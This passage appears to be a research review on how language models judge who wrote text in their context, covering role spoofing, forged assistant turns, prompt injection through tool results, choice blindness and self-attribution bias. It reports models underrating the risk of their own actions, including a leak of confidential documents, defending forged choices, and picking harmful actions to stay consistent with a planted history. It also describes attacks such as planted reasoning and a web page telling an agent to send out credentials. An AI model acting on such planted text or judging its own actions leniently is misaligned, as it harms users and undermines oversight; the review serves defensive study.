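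Genuine transcripts provide the false alarm rate, and researchers should replay them through the same software as the planted ones. Researchers seldom have genuine examples of a model committing serious misconduct, so when a test begins with a planted example, a high rate of disowning the text is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that some models are more likely to claim coding work as their own when it succeeded, so the genuine and planted work should succeed equally often.

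Who wrote the "genuine" turns also affects what a test measures. Wang and colleagues compared 14 models on the same 198 conversations from public datasets, with one assistant turn either left alone or replaced. The tested models had not written the original turns either, so the comparison measures whether a model detects that one turn doesn't match the turns around it, not whether it recognises its own writing.

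The wording of the question can change the result greatly. On coding transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 had a balanced accuracy of 53% when Wang and colleagues asked only whether it had written every word, and 86% when the question explained how prefills work and listed clues to look for. A neutral question avoids suggesting an answer, but a model may not account for the possibility that someone edited its words unless the question mentions it, so it makes sense to try several wordings and report the false alarm rate for each. Nguyen and colleagues also asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, and three of the Qwen models almost always answered no, with or without a prefill.

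Style is harder to remove. Wang and colleagues had the tested model write the planted text itself, using samples of its ordinary answers as a guide. They then had another model rephrase that text without changing the argument, to see how much the new style added to detection.

Researchers found that their own testing software was adding hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. The transcript viewer didn't show the tags, but Claude Opus 4.5 received them and sometimes cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. On one set of chats, removing the tags changed how often Claude denied writing the text by 24 percentage points. Researchers therefore have to inspect the raw text that the model receives.

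### Tests borrowed from memory research

Researchers have already adapted source-monitoring tests for language models. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models a list of word pairs. For some pairs the user supplied both words, and for others the model had to generate the second word. The model then labeled each second word as the user's or its own and rated its confidence from 1 to 6. When the questions came after the whole list, models correctly identified the source of 66% of the user's words and 48% of their own.

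Those percentages mix sensitivity with bias, as in the example of the two imaginary models. Without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 27B misidentified the source of all its own words in 376 of 400 runs, because it strongly tended to attribute words to the user. A model that attributed every word to the user would be right about all the user's words without being able to tell the sources apart.

Ranjan and colleagues didn't falsify any of the records. A researcher could adapt their test by replacing some of the model's words after it produced them, then asking the model whether each word came from the user, itself or someone else. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on their 14 models, asking them to choose among possible sources for a suspicious turn and to identify inserted sentences.

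The modified test, which leaves the suggested answer out of the options, has also only been proposed for models. The researcher would forge a reply that recommends coffee without criticising tea, then measure how much less often the model picks tea over coffee and, in separate trials, tea over fruit juice, than it does without the forged reply. If it picked tea less often only against coffee, it would be following the answer it had been given. If it also picked tea less often against juice, the forged reply would have weakened the preference for tea itself, or led the model to infer that the user didn't want tea.

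A question of fact would avoid that ambiguity. The context could include a document that mentions a hammer, along with a forged turn that calls the tool a screwdriver. The researcher could then ask whether the document mentioned a hammer or a wrench. A model that did worse after the forged turn would be failing to use information that was still in its context.

Another proposed test would adapt Lindsay's instruction that the story held no correct answers. The researcher would tell the model that its earlier reply was wrong, then ask the question again. If the model still chose coffee more often than it would have without the forged reply, it would probably not be deferring to that reply deliberately. Wang and colleagues gave a weaker warning, telling the model only that some of the text might be planted and that it should continue as normal if the text sounded like its own.

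## How a model infers who wrote a passage

A model has two clues to who wrote a passage, its role label and its writing style. The two agree in ordinary conversations, because text under the user label sounds like a user and text under the assistant label sounds like the model. A model could therefore learn to rely on style and seldom make a mistake. In a planted record, the clues can conflict, as when a web page contains a sentence that sounds like a request from the user. Ye and colleagues argue that models rely on style in such cases. They call this error role confusion, meaning that the model treats text as coming from a trusted source because it sounds like that source.

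### Looking for roles inside the model

To test this, they needed a way to find out which role a model assigns to a passage without asking it. At each of its layers, a model computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. For each role r, it learns a list of weights w and a constant b, which turn the activations h into a probability:

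P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

The product w_r · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The denominator sums over all the roles, so the probabilities add up to 1. The model itself does not change.

Most questions in ordinary conversations appear under the user label, so a probe trained on them could score well just by detecting questions. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of web text for each model and put every passage under five labels: system, user, assistant, tool and the label that some models have for private reasoning. The words were the same in all five copies, so the probe could tell them apart only by the label's effect on the activations. The researchers also added filler text so that the probe could not use a passage's position to identify its label.

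They then tried the probe on a short conversation about growing tomatoes, which they had held with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The probe gave the reasoning role an average probability of 85% on the model's reasoning, 3% on the user's words and 5% on the model's answers. When the researchers deleted every label, the figure for the reasoning was still 83%. When they put the whole conversation under a single user label, it was 85%, and the probe gave the user role only 2% on the same text. Although the probe had learned to detect only labels, the style of the reasoning produced nearly the same result with no label or with the wrong one.

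Those three figures come from one conversation and one model, gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues note on their website that this model separates all the roles especially well, while fewer models have a clearly separate signal for reasoning. They also tested 200 conversations on four open models. Users' messages scored between 84% and 100% as user text under the correct label, and between 76% and 88% under a tool label. The wrong label lowered the score by only 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model.

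Position can outweigh a label too. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the very start of the context scored close to 100% as system text, while a real system message that began at the hundredth token scored about 5%.

A witness also judges where a memory came from by its qualities, but usually has little other evidence by the time of the test, whereas the model still has the correct label in its context, just before the text.

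### The same argument in different words

Ye and colleagues next tested whether style affects what a model does. Their attack plants text that imitates a model's private reasoning and concludes that a forbidden request is acceptable. It raised six OpenAI models' compliance with a standard set of harmful requests from at most 4% each to an average of about 60%. The GPT-5 models complied less often, at 17% to 52%. Absurd reasons worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models weren't weighing the argument.

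The researchers then had another model reword each piece of planted reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the target model's characteristic style. Average success fell from 61% to 10%, with drops in every model. In gpt-oss-20b, the original versions had scored 79% as the model's own reasoning, compared with 68% for its real reasoning and 29% for the reworded versions. Changing only the sentence structure lowered success to 26%, while changing only the pronouns had little effect.

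If role confusion causes these failures, higher scores should go with more failures. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest-scoring group. But half the attempts used the original wording and half used the reworded versions, so this result partly repeats the previous one.

In 1,000 trials, an agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page containing a planted command to send out a file of credentials. Only the text around the command varied. The agent obeyed in 2% of the trials where the command scored lowest as user text and in 70% of those where it scored highest.

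Some of the surrounding texts claimed that the command came from the user, which might have made the agent obey for other reasons. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that controlled for the claimed role. They estimated that a command that scored 10 percentage points higher as user text still had about 1.8 times the odds of success.

### From a readable signal to a cause

A probe shows that a simple formula can extract some information from a model's activations, but not that the model uses the information or that the researchers have described it correctly. For instance, a reasoning label also indicates what kind of text is likely to come next. A probe trained on such labels may partly measure that expectation, which text in the style of reasoning would raise regardless of who wrote it. The tomato conversation fits this interpretation and role confusion equally well.

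The rewording test shows that style affects success, but it has a similar gap because rewording changes the input and so changes everything the model computes from it. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) ran a more direct test by altering the activations and leaving the text alone. On gpt-oss-20b, pushing activations along the role signal changed how often planted commands succeeded. Successful commands had also scored as more user-like than unsuccessful ones at all 12 layers measured.

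On Qwen3-30B, the role score didn't predict success, and changing the role signal had no effect. Changing a different internal signal, which Russinovich derived from cases where the model did or didn't obey, did affect the outcome. Ye and colleagues had found that style outweighed labels in Qwen3-30B too. Style can therefore affect a model's role signal more than labels do, even when that signal doesn't determine the model's behavior.

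Even the gpt-oss-20b result is weaker than the term "role confusion" suggests. In 96% of cases, the planted command read as more tool-like than the genuine text beside it. Planted commands with relatively high user scores succeeded more often, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model mistook them for the user's.

The layer also matters. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, trained a probe on Qwen-2.5-7B to tell whether a command was an instruction to follow or material to process. The probe worked even when quotation marks suggested the wrong answer. They then copied the role component of the activations between paired requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator. Copying never changed the model's choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but changed it in 82% to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22. The probe could read the role at earlier layers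 than those where copying had much effect. However, both requests were genuine instructions, so the copied component may have carried information about the tool as well as the role.

In a separate test, editing the role component at layer 24 lowered the success rate of planted commands from 46% to 26%. Together, these experiments make it likely that a role signal affects behaviour in some models, but they don't show that it causes every failure.

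### Labels leave a mark too

Models don't ignore labels. Ye and colleagues could train their probes only because identical text produced different activations under different labels.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, studied this effect in 25 open models by putting the same message under the assistant, user or system label, so the models couldn't use style to infer who wrote it. In 13 models, the activations for the assistant version were clearly separate from those for the other two. Seven of those 13 could also identify which messages were their own, and none of the other 12 could. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 77% when the message had the assistant label and at most 7% otherwise.

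The researchers then edited the activations of six of the seven models, giving an assistant message the internal mark of a user message. After the edit, the models identified the message as their own at most 7% of the time. In a number-guessing game, the writer of one message said they had chosen the secret number. A model should invite a guess if it wrote that message and make a guess if the user did. Changing the mark also shifted which of these the model did, even though nobody had asked who wrote the message.

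One of the seven models was gpt-oss-20b, which also treated reasoning-style text as reasoning when it had a user label. The two results are compatible if models rely on the label unless the style strongly contradicts it. Li and colleagues define a message as the model's own if it has the assistant label, whoever wrote it, so their results show that the models recognised the label, not necessarily their own writing.

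### Rules that agree until someone plants text

Models rely on style even though the software marks each message with special tokens that typed text can't produce. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, needs only two layers to read those markers correctly. They argue that models still fail to do so because ordinary training does little to favor the correct rule.

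They begin by scoring each word by how typical it is of users:

ℓ(x) = log [P(x | user) / P(x | tool)]

A word three times as common in users' messages as in tool output scores about 1.1, and a word equally common in both scores 0. Let C be a weighted average of these scores over a passage, and let r be the label, with +1 for user and −1 for tool. In a simplified form, the network computes

z = (1 − w)C + wr

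The model treats the passage as the user's if z is positive and as tool output if z is negative. The weight w sets how much the label counts.

For a genuine tool result, C might be −0.8 and the label is −1, so z is negative for any weight w. If someone plants a user-like command in the tool result, C might rise to +0.8 while the label stays at −1. With w = 0.3, z is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.26, and the network wrongly attributes the command to the user. With w = 0.6, z is −0.28, and the attribution is correct. The network needs a weight above about 0.44 to get this case right, but it can't learn that from ordinary conversations because every weight works on them.

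A high weight isn't enough either, because the network also has to find the real label. If it mistakes a typed imitation for the real label, r is wrong. Ordinary conversations don't expose this error, since they rarely contain imitations.

Edelman and colleagues trained a small network on artificial conversations to see which rules networks learn in practice. At first it relied on content and ignored imitation labels. After they trained it on examples with misleading content, it learned to resist these but began to mistake imitation labels for real ones.

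A full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, showed the same lack of transfer. It initially misattributed every misleading passage in the tests. After training against misleading content, it was right on all new examples of that kind, but on only 36% of the examples with imitation labels in other formats and none with labels that imitated Qwen's own. Training against imitation labels fixed those errors completely but did not improve its answers on misleading content. A model that passes one kind of test may therefore have learned a different shortcut.

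### Models that outsiders can't inspect

Probes need access to activations, which companies don't give outsiders for closed models such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 5. Developers can still probe their own models, and according to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic describes probes for Claude Opus 5 that flag planted instructions. Outsiders have to compare behaviour, and similar behaviour doesn't prove that two models work the same way inside.

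At first, rewording planted reasoning made it less successful in closed OpenAI models as well as open ones. By June 2026, though, Ye and colleagues reported that leading closed models mostly resisted the attack. They think these models have learned to distrust text that sounds like reasoning, without getting better at telling where it came from. They inferred this from what the models write and couldn't check it without access to activations. If they are right, the models may also doubt their own real reasoning.

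Edelman and colleagues tested closed models more directly. They replayed conversations and asked the models whether a passage came from a tool. One version used misleading content without imitation labels. The other added imitation labels to random web text, whose content gave no clue to its source. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content, while Gemini 3.6 Flash hardly ever made mistakes with it but failed on imitation labels. The results depended on the wording of the question, so they are better evidence that models differ than that they rank in a fixed order.

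The researchers also combined both kinds of false clue in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for testing agents. A model might refuse some of the planted tasks even if the user asked for them, so the researchers compared planted requests with real ones.

| Model | Carried out when the user asked | Carried out when planted in a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
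| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

For three of these models, a planted request was about as effective as a real one. The set-up favored the attacker, because the software passed planted text to the model without altering any characters. With AgentDojo's default formatting, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5, and with another common format it worked on both. The findings about gpt-oss-20b's activations may not apply to these models, but the broader problem of false clues to authorship clearly does.

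### Training models to rank their sources

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks developers above users and users above tool results. AI developers have since built on the idea. For example, *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides conflicting instructions for training frontier models by reinforcement learning, and tests the trained models against people who adapt their attacks.

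Such training can fail in two ways. A model may misjudge which source an instruction came from, or judge it correctly and still obey the wrong source. Ye and colleagues blame misjudgement. In 160 conflicts between system and user instructions, their probe scores for gpt-oss-20b predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74. But *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in only 10% of conflicts, even though its activations contained a readable signal of how to resolve them. At least part of that model's problem may be that it obeys the wrong source even when it has judged the sources correctly.

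The hierarchy also affects models unevenly. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open models on conflicts that varied position, role and label separately. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases. The gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy when it had any effect. Surface differences between the sources matter too. In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages. The average gain was only 3 percentage points, but language shouldn't affect a model that identifies sources by their labels.

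Training a model to rank sources can even help an attacker. If the model reliably follows users over web pages, an attacker gains more by making text on a web page look like a user's message. The training is useful only to the extent that the model also identifies the source correctly.

### Building the role into every token

Some researchers want to change how models receive text. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) points out that standard models use the same conversion for trusted and untrusted text. The word "delete" gets the same initial numbers whether it comes from the developer or a stranger's email, so the model has to infer the source from the surrounding tokens.

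One remedy adds a second embedding for the role. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does this in Llama-3.1-8B, using

input(t) = E_token(x_t) + E_role(h_t)

where x_t is the token at position t and h_t is the level of authority of the message it belongs to. Every word then carries its role with it, and the model doesn't have to look back for a label. Other designs leave gaps in the position numbers between messages or process each role in a separate stream. Edelman and colleagues report that such designs have made models more resistant to planted instructions, but that nobody had tested them against imitation labels.

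A role embedding should make imitation harder, since typing a false label doesn't change the embedding that the software assigns. The model still has to learn to use it. In ordinary conversations the embedding matches the style of the text, as a label does, so training would probably need examples in which the embedding and the style conflict.

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and compares its role signal with the software's record. Edelman and colleagues trained probes to do this on whole conversations made of random tokens, so the content gave no clue to the role. The probe flagged a tool result if any part of it registered as something other than tool output. On two open models, it caught more than 99% of the planted passages that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts. It raised no false alarms on about 2,150 genuine samples, though with a sample that size the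 true false alarm rate could still be around 0.14%. The probe can't catch a planted instruction that succeeds without passing for another role.

All of these remedies depend on the software assigning the right role. It does so for a web page, which arrives through a tool and gets a tool label, but it gives a forged assistant turn a genuine assistant label. A role embedding would then mark every word of the forged turn as the model's own, and a probe that compared the two records would find no mismatch if the model relied on the label. Relying on labels protects a model from a web page that imitates its user, but it also leads the model to accept words that someone else has put in its own turn.

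## Why people and models defend choices they never made

A model that accepts a forged turn as its own may then justify it, much as people defend a choice that a researcher has secretly swapped for their own. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice such a swap.

### The wrong photograph

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the decision. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen.

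Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Including those who reported a suspicion only afterwards raises the figure to at most 26%. More time to think helped a little, but even with unlimited time and two dissimilar faces, participants noticed at once in no more than 27% of trials.

Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations to be as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. Some participants mentioned features that only the second face had, which can't have been their reasons for choosing the first. Others gave reasons that fitted only the first face. For example, one participant held a picture of a solemn woman and said they had chosen her because she smiled. That participant evidently still remembered something about the first face, but didn't object to the second.

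Johansson and colleagues suggest that people may also make up their reasons for real choices, since these explanations sound so much like the ones people give for choices they never made. The experiment can't establish this, because true and invented explanations can sound equally confident.

### Arguing for the other side

Few people have much at stake in a choice between two strangers' faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, therefore tried a similar swap with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a hidden paper slip had reversed two of the statements and left the ratings as they were. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to strongly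 agree that they should be allowed to. The experimenter also repeated the reversed opinion as a question, which gave people an easy chance to disagree.

Participants caught just under half of the reversals, and 69% of them accepted at least one. At least once, 53% argued unambiguously for the opposite of what they had first said. People with extreme ratings noticed more often but still missed 31% of the reversals at the two ends of the scale. It is unclear whether they noticed more often because they cared more or because the reversal moved their answer further, such as from a 1 to a 9 rather than from a 4 to a 6.

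Hardly anyone suspected a trick. Those who objected said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. This was a sensible guess, since people misread forms far more often than anyone secretly alters them.

Forgetting is at most part of the explanation, because people miss the swaps even minutes after choosing. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes a field study in which witnesses picked a person from a line-up and then saw a different person presented as their pick. Those who had picked the right person were more likely to say afterwards that they had noticed the swap, but no more likely to notice it straight away. People may also not check that they got what they chose because, as Johansson and colleagues point out, someone who reaches for a bottle of beer very seldom ends up with a glass of milk.

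Whether people accept an altered record depends heavily on its subject. *Self-delivered misinformation* reports that participants accepted only 10% of the changes researchers made to their answers about their own past rule-breaking.

An accepted swap can also affect later choices. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) reviews a follow-up study in which participants saw the same pairs of faces a second time. They chose the face they had first chosen 93% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 57% of the time after a swap. *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (Cochran, 2015) reports a figure of 43% when they hadn't noticed the swap. The 43% figure is harder to interpret, because people probably miss swaps most often when they had little preference to begin with, and such people would be less consistent anyway.

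### Witnesses who read their own statements

Cochran also tested whether an altered record changes what people remember, which would link choice blindness to the misinformation effect. 180 students watched slides in which someone steals a woman's wallet, then answered ten questions about the slides on 15-point scales. They later reviewed a set of answers, three of which Cochran had moved by four points. Half the students believed the set contained their own earlier answers, and half believed it contained another participant's. When the students answered the questions again, their memories had shifted towards the altered answers.

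The shift was larger among students who believed the answers were someone else's. Cochran had predicted this, reasoning that people can compare a false version of their own answer with their memory of giving it, but have no reason to be suspicious just because someone else's answer differs from their own.

Scientific American's *Picture this* describes the published version of this work, which appeared in 2016 and introduced the term "memory blindness" for a failure to recognise one's own memories. In its second experiment, witnesses picked a suspect and later saw a different pick attributed to them. Of those who didn't notice the swap, 54% changed their pick when asked again, and 57% of these changes were toward the altered record. So about 31% of the people who missed the swap went along with it.

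Cochran and colleagues compare these experiments with a murder case in Oregon. A woman who had been shot at a campsite in 2003 failed to pick the suspect out of a line-up. Police then asked her leading questions until she identified him as the gunman. A month later, she again failed to pick him out, and she had no memory of the interview. After reviewing her answers from the interview, she came to believe that he was the gunman, and at trial she said that she "always knew it was him". A jury convicted him in 2005, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2014. We can't tell from one case what changed her mind, but her position was unusually similar to a language model's, because she had access to the interview only through a record of it.

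A false record can also concern something a person did. Nash and Wade, for example, used doctored video in 2009 to study false confessions.

### When the original choice is still in view

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested choice blindness in both people and language models. In the human test, 50 paid online workers each picked the better answer in 20 pairs of AI answers, a kind of judgement that companies use to train chat models. For four of these choices, Wu then showed the worker the rejected answer, labelled as their selection, and asked them to justify it. Workers did not object to 91% of these swaps.

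Some of the workers who never objected during the task had probably noticed the manipulation, since nine of them described it in a questionnaire afterwards. The choices may also have been close to arbitrary, because the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and tossing a coin would give about 50%. Wu argues that such blindness threatens the data used to train models, but each worker's click had already recorded the real choice. The experiment shows that workers would seldom catch a recording error, not that they make wrong choices.

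Wu then had 15 models choose between two answers and explain their choice. The next message presupposed that the model had preferred the other answer and asked what made it stronger. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%. Models that accept the false account can be as inventive as people in justifying it. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 rejected one answer as "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised the same answer as "focused, clear, and relevant" when told it had chosen it.

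The nine models did far better than the workers, but they had an easier task. Each model's original reply was still in its context, and the only false text was the user's description of that reply. A participant still holding the photograph they had chosen would presumably have noticed the swap too. A forged turn is a closer equivalent of the card trick.

In another condition, Wu had the models state only the label of their choice, without explaining it. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false account rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance also rose significantly in three other models and fell in one, while six still corrected the user almost every time.

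Wu concludes that models such as DeepSeek-R1 detect the error by shallow matching against their earlier text, without real self-monitoring. The result suggests that DeepSeek-R1 had no separate knowledge of its choice. But the label was still in the context and contradicted the user. DeepSeek-R1 gave it less weight than the user's claim, perhaps because a single letter is easier to overlook or treat as a slip than a paragraph of argument. Choosing without an explanation may also have produced weaker preferences, and Wu found that models accept a false account more often when their preference is weak. The six models that kept correcting the user could do so by reading the label, so their success doesn't show self-knowledge either.

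Open pressure had a much larger effect. When the user described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median model gave way in 91.4% of cases. (This figure covers 13 of the 15 models because a coding error had mixed the two conditions for the other two.) Models that could state their choice correctly still abandoned it, so misreading the record can't explain the effect. Giving way isn't always a mistake, because the user's opinion is a reason to prefer one of two answers that are about equally good. A false statement about what the model said earlier gives it no such reason.

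### Choices that exist only once they are written down

Most of the models in Wu's study are now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, used two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to ask a more basic question: whether a model has made any choice before it writes one down.

Shkolnikov showed the models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run contains the same text up to that point, so a model is in the same state each time. If it is later asked for its choice and names option 3 in one run and option 7 in another, the difference must have arisen when it answered. The models' answers were spread over all ten options.

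When the context instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Shkolnikov also let the model pick an option at random and wrote the result into the history. The model then ranked the recorded option highest in about 99% of cases. This differs from the follow-up with faces, where participants said which face they liked now. The models were answering a question about an earlier choice, so the written record was the right thing to consult. But a model that relies on the record would have no way to tell a true record of a secret choice from a false one.

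The models' explanations also followed the recorded choice. If the context had already supplied a reason, the models gave that reason. Otherwise, they produced one that suited the recorded option, even though it had been picked at random. These explanations can still be true. A model that reliably recommends tea may correctly say that tea is gentler over several cups. But it works out that explanation afterward, from the same text anyone else could read, and it would explain a forged recommendation of coffee the same way.

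Models also make excuses for single words they didn't choose. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open models, including several from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 families. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word before the model continued. After "scarf" appeared throughout one of its answers, Gemma 3 27B remarked on the odd word and explained, "I was trying to be playful". Qwen2.5-72B apologised for writing "rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!" Another model blamed a typo in the user's question, although the question had no typos.

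Fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that a word had been substituted. The comparison with people is closer here than in Wu's test, because the software had removed the original word. Like the participants in the park who thought they had marked the wrong box, the models attributed the anomaly to a common kind of mistake. However, the test was harsh because the software kept replacing words while the model tried to explain, and most of the answers became incoherent.

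### Sticking with an answer because it is there

People also come to favour an option because they think they chose it, a tendency known as choice-supportive bias. In a 2007 experiment by Henkel and Mather, which Cochran describes, people chose between pairs of options such as two cars, each with good and bad features. A week later, the researchers told them which options they had chosen, sometimes falsely. People attributed more of the good features to whichever option they believed they had chosen, even features that had not been listed for either option.

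Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, looked for a similar bias in models. They could do something that is impossible with people, which is to obtain an answer and then remove every trace of it. The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B and went as follows:

1. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers recorded its answer and its confidence.
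2. They put the question to the model again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx".
3. The new prompt also described advice from another model, which agreed, disagreed or was blanked out. It gave that model's accuracy as somewhere between 50% and 100%. The adviser didn't exist.
4. Gemma gave a final answer.

The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. With the answer visible, the model switched only when the adviser disagreed, and then in 39.2% of cases, compared with 85.0% of such cases when the answer was hidden. Showing the model its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points.

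Gemma's extra confidence was unjustified because its first answer gave it almost no new information. It had answered these questions directly, and everything it had used to answer was still available the second time. Relying on an earlier answer is often reasonable, though, and an agent that spent an hour investigating a problem should give its conclusion some weight.

Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. If it is confident in its answer to degree p and an adviser with accuracy a picks the other option, its confidence should become

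p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

If a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%. The model should be less sure but keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, a fall that large would take it to about 37%, and it would switch. With the answer visible, the fall was still twice what it should have been, after correcting for the boost from seeing the answer. So a visible answer and a contrary opinion both influence the model more than they should, in opposite directions. That may be why the models in Wu's study could keep a choice when a user calmly misdescribed it, then drop it as soon as the user argued.

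Kumaran and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out why a visible answer has this effect. In one, they asked the model which of two numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly, and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the forged answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers, so it wasn't just copying whatever it saw. It still kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases. Some of those failures may be due to the advice, since the figure averages over all the kinds of advice. This experiment is the closest of the three to a forged turn, but its questions were easy to check. The researchers didn't forge answers to the latitude questions, where the model was less sure and would have found an error harder to spot.

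The second experiment tested whether models simply trust the context more than their training. The researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the evidence was in the context along with the answer. The bias was about as large as before. Models changed their answer in 17.2% of cases when it was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

In the third, they told the model that the earlier answer came from a different model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The bias therefore required the model to take the answer for its own, not just see it.

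Cochran's students showed the opposite pattern, since false answers influenced them more when the answers seemed to be someone else's. The two experiments measured different things, and the answers Gemma kept were mostly ones it had really given. Still, a plausible reason for the difference is that the students could remember their real answers, while a model has no trace of a reply that the software has removed, so presenting an answer as the model's own can only increase its influence.

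GPT-4o and o1-preview, the two OpenAI models in the study, showed the same bias as Gemma. Both date from 2024, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

### Judging one's own work

Agents often have to check their own actions, for example by reviewing code they have just written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model judges an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as the model's own. The study compares ratings of identical actions placed either in a user's message at the start of a new conversation or in the model's own turn. In the second case, the model rates the action either at the end of that turn or in the next one. The ten models tested include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and are newer than most of Wu's and Kumaran's.

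All the models were more lenient in at least some settings when the action was in their own turn. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code. On software repairs, where a set of tests shows whether the code works, ratings in a new conversation separated good code from bad with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the code was in the model's previous turn and to 0.89 when the model rated it in the same turn. Scores rose mainly for code that didn't work, so the models became worse at catching their own mistakes. In a simulation where an agent could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and at 0 when the leak was its own.

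The same model found the same bug when the code arrived in a user's message. A model may miss a bug for the same reason that it wrote one, but that would apply in both cases, so it can't account for the difference. Letting models reason more didn't reliably help.

When the code was in a user's message, telling the model who wrote it made little difference. The average score changed by no more than about half a point out of 10, whether the message credited the model itself, another model, or nobody. Kumaran and colleagues, by contrast, removed a bias just by crediting the answer to another model. The two results are compatible if a model needs more than a statement in a user's message to treat work as its own, but stops treating work as its own when told otherwise. Neither study tested both effects on the same task.

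At least for code, placing text in the model's own turn wasn't enough to produce the bias either. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code placed in Claude's turn, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. The bias was much stronger when the model had written the code itself, which suggests that it recognises its own work in some way. That fits G. and Lindsey's finding that models predict their own text with far more confidence than other text under the same label. A model may therefore judge a forged turn more leniently if it closely imitates the model's own style.

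Coding tasks may not be typical, but Khullar and colleagues also used 200 prepared scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. The tested models had written none of the actions in these scenarios, yet they still underestimated the risk when the action appeared in their own turn. The simplest precaution for an agent's developer is to copy the action into a new conversation and ask for the rating there, which removes the assistant label along with the rest of the history.

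## How a record of past misconduct affects the next decision

A model that judges its own past actions too leniently may also be more willing to repeat them. HistoryAnchor-100, a benchmark from May 2026, tests what models do after a record of misconduct, using 100 short scenarios in ten high-stakes fields. In each scenario, the model reads about three harmful past actions and picks the next action from four options, two safe and two harmful. The benchmark supplies the past actions, so the model never chose them.

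### One sentence about consistency

With a neutral system message, the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models chose harm in 0% of cases. Some of the other models among the 17 tested did so often, including DeepSeek V4 Pro at 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 76%. (Picking at random would give 50%.) Adding one sentence to the system message that asked the model to stay consistent with the history raised the rate of harmful choices to 91% for Claude Opus 4.7, 93% for GPT-5.4, 96% for GPT-5.5 and 98% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

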